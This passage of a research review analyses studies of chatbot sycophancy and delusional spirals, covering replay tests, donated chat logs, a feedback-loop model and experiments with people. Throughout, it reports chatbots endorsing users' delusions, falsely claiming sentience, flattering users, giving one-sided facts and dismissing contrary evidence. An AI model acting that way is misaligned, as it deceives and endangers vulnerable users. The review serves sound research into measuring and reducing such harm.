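Length alone seems to have little effect. In the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the technical conversation slightly lowered inappropriate agreement, even though it was 32,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models read). Compared with that conversation, long conversations that matched the supposed user's persona raised inappropriate agreement in 13 of 14 models, by as much as 10.5 points. But the researchers tried only one length, and a much longer neutral conversation might have a different effect.

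Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, used about the same amount of text, some 30,000 tokens, but filled it with a developing delusion. One of the researchers spent 116 turns talking to an early version of GPT-5 as "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot was calling itself Anima, claiming to be conscious and helping Lee keep a log of "glitches". The researchers then tested five other models with none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all 116. Each test ended with one of several worrying messages, such as Lee saying he wants to stop taking his psychiatric medication. Human raters scored each reply for risk and for safety, each from 0 to 3.

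The same conversation history had opposite effects on different models. GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.65 with no history and did not change significantly. In the two safer models, the history raised the safety score instead. GPT-5.2's rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns. Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then fell to 2.47 with the full history.

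The history changed Gemini's reply to the medication message. Without the history, Gemini warned that seeing patterns others miss is often a sign of an approaching crisis. After 50 turns, it still urged Lee to stay on his mood stabilisers, but now because they protected his ability to catalogue glitches. Nicholls and colleagues call this harm reduction within the frame, and point out that it leaves the delusion intact. GPT-5.2 instead treated the history as evidence that Lee was at risk. When he asked in a different test message whether the chatbot was sending its replies directly into his mind, GPT-5.2 quoted his earlier remark that it was the only part of reality he was certain of, and called this a red flag.

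In the linear loop, GPT-4o and Gemini behave as if m were positive, because they agree more when the user is more deluded. For GPT-5.2 and Claude, m looks negative over the first 50 turns, so their replies would dampen a rise in the user's confidence, as long as the user responds to objections at all.

This evidence is limited because it comes from one conversation. Each model gave a single reply per prompt, only 12 prompts appeared at all three lengths, and the raters knew how much conversation came before each reply. The conversation also became more extreme as it grew, so Nicholls and colleagues say they can't attribute the effects to length alone.

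*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of content. It compares matched conversations in which a user's distress escalates, with and without a delusion. While the distress was mild, the delusion raised the odds that models would intervene by about 60%. Once the user was at risk of harm, the delusion made the smaller open-source models less likely to intervene, even though they detected the distress about equally well in both versions. Of the open-source models' replies that validated the user's feelings, 73% to 81% were unsafe in the conversations with a delusion, compared with 28% to 38% in those without.

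Together these results suggest that content matters more than length, but it is unclear why more history made GPT-5.2 safer while its successor, GPT-5.4, got worse in DelusionEval. The effect of history may reverse as a conversation grows. The first few dozen messages may help distinguish a delusion from a philosophical question or a piece of fiction. DelusionEval's histories already include up to 20 messages before the researchers add more, and by then further messages may mostly add pressure to stay in character. Claude's rise and partial fall fits this explanation, as does the reversal that Aquilina and colleagues found. But the differing results may just as well come from the test material, since Lee's symptoms were close to a textbook case, whereas real logs mix delusions with romance, poetry and everyday topics such as lunch.

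### The right baseline for newer models

DelusionEval also compares models on the short histories, without the extra messages. The table gives the share of replies that showed three of the behaviours.

| | Endorses the delusion | Misrepresents itself as sentient | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
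| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5, large | 19.4% | 26.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.5, small | 9.0% | 10.9% | 5.7% |

The first two rows differ widely, even though GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies. Across all four delusional behaviours, the transcripts score 86.2% and the rerun 50.3%. Moore and colleagues say they expected a gap because they had deliberately chosen harmful passages, starting for each behaviour with those where the original chatbot had shown it most often.

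Chance alone can produce a gap of this size. Suppose a chatbot endorses a delusion in half of its replies, at random, and a researcher keeps only the ten-reply passages with at least eight endorsements. In those passages, the chatbot endorses the delusion in 82% of its replies on average, but if it answered the same messages again, it would do so in about 50%.

A newer model's score should therefore be compared with the rerun. GPT-5.4's 15.6% for delusional behaviour is 71 points below the transcripts but only 35 below the GPT-4o rerun, so about half of the apparent improvement disappears. Every model in the study scored below the transcripts, but Grok 4.20 (70.0%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (56.0%) did worse than the GPT-4o rerun, so all of their apparent improvement disappears. Even the comparison with the rerun is biased a little against GPT-4o, because the researchers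 picked passages where GPT-4o in particular had usually gone wrong. A new model with different weak spots would look better on those passages than it really is.

The selection has the opposite effect in the last column. The researchers looked for passages where the original chatbot had discouraged self-harm, which makes the transcripts look better.

Neither a model's size nor its age predicts its results well. The large Qwen model endorsed delusions about twice as often as the small one, and GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo. A model that scores low for delusions can still be unsafe, since the small Qwen model hardly ever discouraged self-harm. The researchers found that the large Qwen model, in its reasoning, often justified a harmful reply by classifying the conversation as role-play or creative writing. Nicholls and colleagues saw the same in Grok, which sometimes noted in its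 reasoning that the user seemed to be role-playing but never asked the user about it.

### How hard is it for a chatbot to change course?

When a conversation is replayed to test a chatbot, the chatbot has to continue from replies that it might never have written. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, does this deliberately to test whether a new model can recover from an older one's mistakes. Its results from December 2025 used real conversations about suicide and self-harm that users had shared as feedback. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1.

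The results for sycophancy were different. In simulated conversations, where Opus 4.5 wrote its own side from the start, it scored at least 70% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1. But when it continued replayed conversations in which an older Claude may have been sycophantic, it changed course only 10% of the time. The smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time, which Anthropic attributes to training that emphasised pushback, sometimes more than users might like. The 10% is hard to interpret because Anthropic didn't select conversations with bad replies, so many may have contained nothing to correct. Still, the results suggest that a chatbot that rarely starts a spiral can be poor at ending one. This would affect users who continue an old chat after the model is updated.

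### The app and the programming interface

Moore's and Nicholls's teams both used an API, which lets software send messages directly to a model. Most people use an app or website, which may add standing instructions, safety filters or memory. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested how much this difference matters in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They tried 14 opening messages with both ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through both the API and the chat website, making 56 conversations of 20 turns each. The conversations ran as a closed loop, with Spiral-Bench's trusting seeker as the user. For the website, research assistants copied every message across by hand. They rated each instance of a behaviour from 1 to 3, and the table shows the average total of these ratings per reply.

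| | Harmful behaviour | Protective behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT-4o, website | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| ChatGPT-5, website | 2.26 | 3.22 |

ChatGPT-4o looked much worse when tested through the API than on the website. For ChatGPT-5, the difference in harmful behaviour was well within the margin of error, so no single correction converts API results into website results.

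Moore and colleagues suggest that the rerun in DelusionEval may have scored lower because of selection, or because it lacked the original product's instructions and memory. If GPT-4o usually behaves worse through the API, as it did in Kirgis and colleagues' study, the missing instructions should have raised the rerun's score. That strengthens the case for selection. But memory could still matter, since Kirgis and colleagues switched it off, and the two studies used different versions of GPT-4o.

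On the website, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions to a similar degree for the first few turns but differed starkly in the second half, so a short test can be misleading. Both recommended outside help about equally often overall, but ChatGPT-4o did so most at turn 4 and then less and less, while ChatGPT-5 did so increasingly towards the end. One research assistant noted that ChatGPT-4o had calmed things down for about five turns and then began to escalate rapidly around turn 7. The simulated user was also changing, so these trends can't isolate the effect of conversation length on the chatbot.

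Results can also go out of date without any announcement. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour when tested through the API. In October, under the same name and with the same opening messages, it showed more protective behaviour than harmful behaviour.

Newer models have since replaced all of those in these studies. Anthropic reports that one of the newer models, Claude Mythos 5.1, performed about as well as its predecessor in multi-turn safety tests, and that the safety instructions on Claude's website improved its behaviour. Such an overall score doesn't show whether a model gets better or worse as a conversation goes on.

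### What replay can add to a model of the loop

Researchers could use replay to measure the chatbot's response curve, meaning how likely it is to endorse an idea given how sure the user sounds, what the chatbot has already written and how long the conversation has lasted. Modellers have so far assumed this curve. Chandra and colleagues' chatbot flatters at a constant rate, and *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* assumes that feedback grows in a straight line without limit. Researchers could measure m by changing only how certain the user's last message sounds, and k by rewriting the chatbot's earlier replies.

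The studies so far suggest that the rate is not constant. Suppose a chatbot's π starts at 10% and rises by 4 points every 100 messages. (The slope is GPT-5.4's for delusional behaviour rather than for π, so this is only an illustration.) After about 170 messages, π passes one-sixth, the level at which a naive user's false certainty starts to sustain itself. A 20-message test would find π well below that level.

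Replay can't supply c, because each recorded message answers what the original chatbot wrote and stays the same however firmly the new chatbot has just objected. A new chatbot might challenge a delusion in half of its replies. One user might drop the idea at the first challenge, after two replies on average, while another ignores every challenge for a month. If both users had previously had identical conversations with a different chatbot, replaying those conversations would give the new chatbot a score of 50% for each user. Replay could show how many of Allan Brooks's 50-odd requests for a reality check a newer model would answer honestly, but not whether he would have believed the answers. He argued with Gemini when it gave him an honest answer.

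## What do real conversation logs show about who influences whom?

Unlike replay tests, real chat logs include each user's response to what the chatbot had just written. A group at Stanford has published two studies of the same set of logs. The first, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, from March 2026, counts user and chatbot behaviors. The second, by Mehta and colleagues, estimates the strength of all four links in the loop.

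### Nineteen people and 391,562 messages

Between September 2025 and January 2026, the Stanford researchers advertised a survey asking for chat logs from people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. More logs came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for such people, and journalists referred some of the donors after investigating the events described in their chats. The researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusion, which left 19 people and 4,761 conversations. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. The Stanford group reports that many of its donors took part in these interviews and that their accounts matched their logs.

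The number of messages per person ranges from 125 to 121,415. The heaviest user contributed almost a third of all messages, and the two heaviest together contributed nearly half. Half of all conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. Where the model is recorded, 81% of messages come from chats with GPT-4o.

About half the users had a pseudoscientific theory, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half discussed whether the chatbot was sentient. Sometimes the idea started with the user and sometimes with the chatbot. One user concluded from the chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics that they had invented a way to see into the future. Another pasted in a large amount of text about AI consciousness. A third was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play one of the characters, and fell in love with it. When a user who believed the chatbot was sentient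 showed it articles and acquaintances' accounts that suggested otherwise, the chatbot dismissed this evidence.

### How a language model labelled the messages

The researchers defined 28 behaviours and used Gemini 3 Flash to look for them in 391,562 messages, which were too many to classify by hand. They gave the model each message along with the three before it, and it scored from 0 to 10 how clearly the message showed a given behaviour. For most behaviours, a message with a score of 7 or more was counted as showing it. A message counted as endorsing a delusion if it expressed apparently genuine belief in something impossible or extremely implausible. Fiction, jokes and common beliefs such as astrology did not count.

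Three members of the team then judged 20 messages for each behaviour without seeing Gemini's answers. Gemini usually agreed with the majority of them, but its accuracy varied widely between behaviours. The table shows how often some behaviours occurred, averaged over participants, and how many of Gemini's positive labels the majority confirmed.

| Behaviour | Share of that party's messages | Positive labels confirmed |
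|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the chat | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User treats the chatbot as a person | 18.7% | 10 of 13 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

If the confirmation rate of 4 in 13 is typical, chatbots ascribed grand significance in about 12% of their messages, not 37.5%. The samples are too small to be sure. For users' delusions, 8 confirmations out of 12 are compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 90%. The three people who checked the labels also found the task hard, and all agreed on only 13 of the 20 user messages. Mehta and colleagues report the same precision and recall for their delusion labels as in this 20-message check, so their model of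 the whole corpus seems to depend on the same small test.

### Patterns that suggest influence

Some of the counts look like signs of a feedback loop. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do so within the next three messages were 7.4 times the baseline, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times the baseline. At the same relative point in a chat, a romantic message from either side also predicted more than twice as much remaining conversation, and a chatbot's claim to be sentient predicted over 50% more.

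These comparisons pool everyone's messages. Suppose one person has long romantic chats and another has short chats about inventions. A romantic message then predicts both more romance and a longer conversation, simply because the first person wrote it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* describes its results as correlations. To get closer to measuring influence, a model has to compare each person's messages with others from the same person's chats and account for who wrote what first.

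### A hidden influence that fades

Mehta and colleagues assume that every delusional message leaves behind some influence, which fades as the conversation goes on. Each of the four links has its own store of influence, z. The stores determine the log-odds that the next message endorses a delusion:

user's log-odds = user's baseline + β × z (chatbot to user) + β × z (user to user)

chatbot's log-odds = chatbot's baseline + β × z (user to chatbot) + β × z (chatbot to chatbot)

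Each store changes once per turn of the party it influences:

new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + new delusional messages)

Here β is the strength of a link and λ is how quickly its influence fades, and each link has its own β and λ. When one party influences the other, the new messages are those it has sent since the other last wrote. When a party influences itself, the only new message is its own previous one. Every store resets to zero when a new conversation starts. The baselines and strengths vary from person to person around an average, but everyone shares the same four values of λ, so the heaviest users largely determine them.

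The table shows the average estimates from the latest version of the paper, followed by what they imply for a single delusional message. The last four columns are in log-odds, and the final column sums the message's effect over all later turns as β/(e^λ − 1).

| Link | β | Half-life in turns | Effect on next turn | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | All turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
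| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 1.61 |
| Chatbot to chatbot | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 4.03 |
| User to user | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 3.00 |

Suppose a user writes one delusional message in an otherwise ordinary chat. The chatbot's baseline is −2.57, so it would normally endorse a delusion in 7% of its replies. The user's message adds 5.68 × e^(−1.51) = 1.25, which raises the chance to 21% for the next reply. If that reply doesn't endorse the delusion, the chance falls to 9% for the second reply and 8% for the third. If the first reply does endorse it, the chatbot's influence on itself keeps the chance at 21% for the second reply. If the second reply then doesn't endorse it, the chance for the third is 14%.

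A delusional message from the chatbot has a smaller immediate effect on the user. It raises the chance that the user's next message endorses a delusion from 5% to 8%. The chance falls to 6% for the user's following message.

Mehta and colleagues conclude that users have a strong but short-lived influence on chatbots, while chatbots have a longer-lasting influence on users. Both influences fade quickly, however, with half-lives of less than one turn. The chatbot's influence is larger only from the third turn, when little of either is left. Added up over all turns, one delusional message from a user influences the chatbot more than one from the chatbot influences the user.

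The estimated strength of the user's influence also changed the most between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, it was 2.57, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.16 to 8.31, which includes zero. The revised estimate is 5.68, with an interval from 4.35 to 7.01. The other three estimated strengths hardly changed.

### The chatbot's influence on itself

The strongest influence in the logs was the chatbot's influence on its own later messages. On average, its earlier delusional messages added 1.09 to the log-odds that its next message would be delusional, roughly tripling the odds. The other three links averaged between 0.25 and 0.39 in the earlier version of the paper, which reported almost the same average for the chatbot's influence on itself. That influence also tended to stay high for longer once it had risen. It remained detectably correlated with its own earlier level for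 17 messages, compared with five to nine for the other links.

This link dominates partly because its influence fades slowly and partly because the chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, compared with 15.3% for users, so there was more influence to accumulate. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has set it in motion. They argue that research on sycophancy has focused on how the two parties affect each other and neglected the chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with itself. Developers often try to increase that consistency because users want a chatbot that doesn't contradict itself.

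If the finding is right, a chatbot needs to be able to recover after it has endorsed a delusion. Replay tests such as Anthropic's can measure this, unlike tests that start with a clean conversation.

The user's influence on themselves has a half-life of 2.4 turns, although the beliefs lasted for weeks. The half-life measures how long one message affects what the user goes on to write, not how long the user stays convinced. If a user who still held the belief asked about dinner, the model would treat the influence as fading. The model also carries no influence over from one conversation to the next, although the user remembers earlier conversations and a chatbot with a memory feature may too.

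### Do the chatbot's messages help predict the user's?

Mehta and colleagues tested for influence in both directions by refitting the model without the chatbot-to-user link. The user could still influence the chatbot, and each could still influence itself. This smaller model represents the view that the chatbot merely echoes the user's delusions.

They compared the two models by log-likelihood, which measures how probable each model makes the observed labels. The log-likelihood was −128,698.67 for the full model and −130,192.91 for the smaller one. Doubling the difference gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988. The link adds three parameters (its average strength, its variation between people and its rate of fading). If the link had no effect, a statistic above 16 would occur about once in 1,000 tries.

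With about 181,000 user messages, though, even a slight improvement in prediction produces a very large test statistic. Log-likelihood improves by about 0.008 per user message, which means that the full model gives the correct label a probability that is on average about 0.8% higher in relative terms, such as 80.7% instead of 80%. The test is therefore strong evidence that the chatbot's messages contain some extra information about what the user will write next, but the amount is small.

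This kind of evidence is called Granger causality, after the economist Clive Granger. One series "Granger-causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond those based on the other's past alone. Barometer readings don't cause rain, but they Granger-cause it because they fall before it arrives and improve on a forecast based only on earlier rainfall. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't rule out a hidden common cause or an error in the model's form. In their abstract, they nevertheless call the results the first quantitative evidence that such conversations can form feedback loops of delusion. In a summary on the project's website, they more cautiously call the evidence "consistent with feedback loops".

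### Other explanations for the fit

The topic of a conversation could be a common cause of what both parties write. Suppose half of a user's chats are about a delusional theory, which each party endorses at random in 30% of their messages. The other half are about groceries and contain no delusions. Neither party influences the other, but delusional messages occur only in the theory chats, so the chance that the next message is delusional is 30% after a delusional message from either party, compared with 15% overall.

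The model has a baseline for each person but not for each conversation, so it could count some of this as influence. The two self-influence links seem most likely to be affected, because a topic that lasts for many turns looks much like an influence that fades slowly. Adding a baseline for each conversation would show how much of the chatbot's self-influence remains.

Labeling errors can also create apparent influence. Suppose a user hints at a theory in a message too vague for Gemini to flag, the chatbot's reply spells the theory out, and the user's next message states it plainly. The chatbot's reply then predicts the user's next message, even if the user would have written it anyway. With perfect labels, the user's first message would already have revealed the belief, and the chatbot's reply would have added less to the prediction.

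Another problem, which Mehta and colleagues don't discuss, is that the labelling method may itself produce some of the measured influence between the parties. Gemini labelled each message using the previous three as context. It may label a user's "Yes, let's take the next step" as endorsing a delusion if the chatbot has just announced a portal to another dimension, but not if the chatbot has just suggested a walk. Gemini's instructions were to judge the message itself and use earlier ones only to resolve ambiguity, but short replies are often ambiguous.

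When the user and chatbot take turns, Gemini's input includes each chatbot message when it labels the user's next two messages. According to the fitted model, those two messages receive 82% of the chatbot message's total influence on the user. Labeling errors could also account for the whole first-turn effect on an otherwise quiet user, a rise from 5% to 8%, if a delusional reply led Gemini to flag three more harmless messages in every hundred.

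The researchers could check this by relabelling a sample of user messages with the preceding chatbot message hidden or replaced by a neutral one. The chatbot's influence on itself is less vulnerable to the problem, because only about a quarter of that influence is on a message that Gemini labels with the earlier chatbot message visible.

### What the labels and the sample leave out

The labels are yes or no, so a hesitant endorsement counts the same as a fervent one. A user who went from 60% to 99% confident while mentioning the theory equally often would show no change. In the model, amplification means a rise in how often a delusion appears in the text, which could happen because the user has become surer, more preoccupied, or just busier writing up the theory.

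The model also treats all messages that don't endorse a delusion the same way. A chatbot reply that carefully challenges the user's theory adds zero to the chatbot's influence, just as a reply on an unrelated topic does. The estimates therefore can't show whether honest objections would have helped the user.

These estimates also do not apply to chatbot users in general, because the sample includes only people who felt harmed and whose logs showed delusions. Someone who floated a strange idea, received an enthusiastic reply and lost interest would not have donated a log. If such people are common, the chatbot's influence on a typical user is weaker than these estimates.

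For comparison, *PRISM-X* (2026) scored conversations from outside this group turn by turn and used earlier scores to predict later ones. Both human and simulated users talked to models fine-tuned for personalisation. When a human user's message scored higher for sycophancy, the chatbot's reply tended to score higher too (coefficient 0.15). With simulated users, the reply tended to score lower (−0.08). The user-to-chatbot link therefore isn't limited to people with delusions, and a simulation could have got its sign wrong. But the study didn't measure delusion, and its judge also saw the earlier conversation while scoring each message.

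Even a perfect estimate of one message's influence would not answer the practical question. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) distinguishes the effect of an opening message, the effect of having one whole conversation instead of another, and the effect of a chatbot's policy for choosing replies. In its example, researchers randomly assign people to a civil or a confrontational chatbot and then ask about their attitudes to democracy. People assigned to the same chatbot face the same policy, but their conversations differ because they answer differently.

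Researchers would need to compare chatbot policies to know whether a less agreeable chatbot would have spared the 19 donors harm. The logs make this difficult because changing one reply would change the user's next message, and the conversation would soon differ from any in the logs. The logs also contain little variation in policy, since most of the identified messages come from GPT-4o chats.

### Does the fitted loop run away?

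The published averages allow a rough calculation of where the conversation would settle, which the paper doesn't include. It takes the estimates at face value, as if they were causal. If a party endorses a delusion in a steady share p of its messages, the store of influence it feeds settles at p/(e^λ − 1). Multiplying by β gives the last column of the earlier table times p, so the two equations become:

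user's log-odds = −2.98 + 0.92 × chatbot's share + 3.00 × user's share

chatbot's log-odds = −2.57 + 1.61 × user's share + 4.03 × chatbot's share

The only pair of shares that satisfies both is about 6% for the user and 12% for the chatbot. The shares settle at these levels whether a conversation starts with no delusions or far above them. Near this point, a 1-percentage-point rise in the chatbot's share raises the user's by about 0.07 points, and a 1-point rise in the user's raises the chatbot's by about 0.30. The product of these two effects, the loop gain, is about 0.02, far below 1. Even at the average shares in the logs, 15% and 29%, the loop gain is only about 0.36.

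The calculation leaves out chance bursts of delusional messages, which would raise both shares somewhat, and differences between people, which matter more. The next table compares the average participant with one whose chatbot has a baseline one standard deviation higher. Before any influence builds up, that chatbot endorses delusions in 15% of replies, instead of 7%. If baselines follow the bell curve that the model assumes, about one participant in six has a chatbot with a baseline at least this high.

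| Links included | Average participant | Higher chatbot baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All four | User 6%, chatbot 12% | User 15%, chatbot 89% |
| All except chatbot to user | User 6%, chatbot 12% | User 6%, chatbot 86% |
| All except chatbot to chatbot | User 6%, chatbot 8% | User 7%, chatbot 16% |

For the average participant, removing the chatbot's influence on the user makes almost no difference. For the other participant, it cuts the user's share of delusional messages from 15% to 6%. Removing the chatbot's influence on itself affects that user nearly as much, because the chatbot then produces far fewer delusional messages that could influence them. This supports Mehta and colleagues' emphasis on self-consistency, if the estimate reflects more than the conversation's topic.

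The 89% is a stable extreme, but the chatbot reaches it mostly without the user's help. If the user had no influence, the chatbot's share would still settle at about 83%. The logs would then show a chatbot repeating itself and a user partly following it, rather than two parties driving each other to certainty. Mehta and colleagues have already estimated separate baselines and strengths for each of the 19 participants, so they could calculate how many of the conversations fit this pattern.

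## What have experiments with people measured?

In chat logs, a user's delusional message may follow a chatbot's without being caused by it, because both are about the same topic. Experiments can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to chatbots that differ only in how readily they agree. Any later difference in belief beyond what chance would produce is then due to the chatbots. For ethical reasons, researchers can do this only with mild beliefs, such as a guess about a number puzzle or an opinion about an old quarrel. Most of the experiments test whether the chatbot influences the user, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers compare a sycophantic chatbot with.

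### Examples chosen to fit a guess

Batista and Griffiths point out that examples a chatbot makes up to fit a user's hypothesis are circular evidence, because the chatbot assumed the hypothesis was true in order to produce them.

Suppose many users are trying to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The true rule is "any three even numbers". Each user gives this rule a probability of 20% and a narrower rule, "even numbers that go up by two", a probability of 80%. They tell the chatbot one of the two rules, choosing each with the probability they give it, and the chatbot makes up an example that fits. Examples of the narrow rule always go up by two, and suppose a tenth of the examples of the true rule do too. Then 82% of users see a sequence such as 8-10-12, and their confidence in the narrow rule rises from 80% to 98%. The other 18% see a sequence such as 8-2-20 and correctly abandon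 the narrow rule.

Average belief in the narrow rule is still 80%, because 0.82 × 0.976 = 0.80. Batista and Griffiths prove that, in general, average belief can't change when users voice hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs, because the examples they receive match, on average, what they already expected to see. Most users in the example nevertheless become almost certain of the wrong rule. If an impartial chatbot drew examples from the true rule, the first example would refute the narrow rule for nine users in ten.

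To test the idea, the researchers had 557 people work on a version of a puzzle from 1960, looking for this rule while talking with GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first, but the chatbot chose the later sequences differently for each group.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
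|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| From a fixed random list | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

In a fifth group, the chatbot enthusiastically validated participants but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. On both measures, the chatbot without special instructions and the chatbot that deliberately confirmed guesses gave statistically equivalent results.

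Confidence rose slightly with the ordinary chatbot and fell sharply with the random list, and the fall accounts for nearly all of the 62-point difference between them. The ordinary chatbot mainly kept people from seeing evidence against a wrong guess, so the result is weak evidence of belief amplification. Uneven dropout doesn't explain the gap. With the random list, 16.1% of participants gave no final rating, but even if all of them had kept their original confidence, the average would still have fallen by about 48 points.

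### Agreement compared with disagreement

Political opinions also respond to one-sided evidence. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with disagreeable chatbots made them less so. The sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

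The effect on attitudes came from presenting facts one-sidedly, while validation explained how much people enjoyed the conversation. A company that removed the compliments but kept the selective facts might make its chatbot less pleasant without making it less polarising. Participants also considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, so they resembled the naive users in Chandra and colleagues' simulations more than the informed ones. However, these chatbots were deliberately made sycophantic or disagreeable. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the same research found no effect of standard models on political attitudes.

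Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how justified people feel in a personal conflict in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). In their most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that endorsed or disapproved of their actions. On a seven-point scale, people whose chatbot endorsed their actions rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those whose chatbot disapproved. They were also 0.49 points less willing to make amends, for example by apologising.

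In two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. Sycophantic replies raised people's belief that they were in the right by 2.04 and 1.53 points, and lowered their willingness to make amends by 1.45 and 1.03 points. These effects were larger than those for people's own conflicts, perhaps because people are easier to sway about an imaginary quarrel. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

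Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, and their ratings of how likely they were to return to it were about 13% higher. This could create a second loop, in which agreement leads to more use, which leads to more agreement. Most of the models leave this out because they fix the number of exchanges in advance. However, the experiment measured whether participants intended to return, not whether they did.

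These experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. The 1.04 points are therefore the difference between the effects of approval and disapproval. The sycophantic chatbot may have made people feel more justified, which would be belief amplification, but the difference could also come partly or entirely from the disapproving chatbot making them feel less justified.

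### Agreement compared with neutral advice

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did build a neutral chatbot, using a second call to the model to remove any validating language from the first reply. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or make them worse at considering that person's perspective, than a conversation with the neutral one did. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but these results suggest that disapproval may account for much of the difference they found.

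The same researchers ran a three-week trial in which they randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns each. The conversations were about possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical agreement could do some harm.

Participants' certainty about their views stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. It was higher with the sycophantic chatbot than with the challenging one, but not significantly higher than with the neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot also had no significant effect on intellectual humility or on how favourably people compared themselves with the average person.

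People's feelings about their other sources of advice did change. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot still preferred to ask friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, although they spent as much time with other people. Both effects are small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

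In the linear loop, an undecided friend can stop runaway growth if the user gives the friend's opinion enough weight. The trial suggests that a sycophantic chatbot might reduce that weight even if the user sees the friend as often as before. A direct test would measure how much a friend's objection changes the user's mind after weeks of using each chatbot.

The trial detected no effect on certainty, but it tested a fairly weak form of the loop. The researchers reset the chat history after every conversation, so the chatbot could not build on earlier ones. Participants also chose from a list of 16 topics each time, and nothing led them to develop one idea across sessions.

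### Agreement compared with no chatbot

A chatbot can favour a user's side and still moderate the user's choice. Conlon and Schwardmann had about 1,500 people each make ten decisions from a set of 30, including sharing money with a stranger and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they leaned, then either decided alone or talked for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

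The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but people who leaned in opposite directions still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the gap to widen. When the chatbot was instructed to make people feel confident in their leaning, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot.

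This is probably because even biased advice contains information. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Choices converged more when it gave more opposing arguments and more objective facts. Time spent chatting made no difference, which is evidence against the idea that people just had longer to think.

But the participants also became more confident that they had made the best decision. Someone who had planned to give a stranger most of their money might decide to give half instead, and be more confident in that choice. In a model that uses log-odds to represent belief in a yes-or-no claim, a more moderate belief is also a less certain one, so the model can't represent this person. If a study measured only confidence, this change could look like a move towards an extreme.

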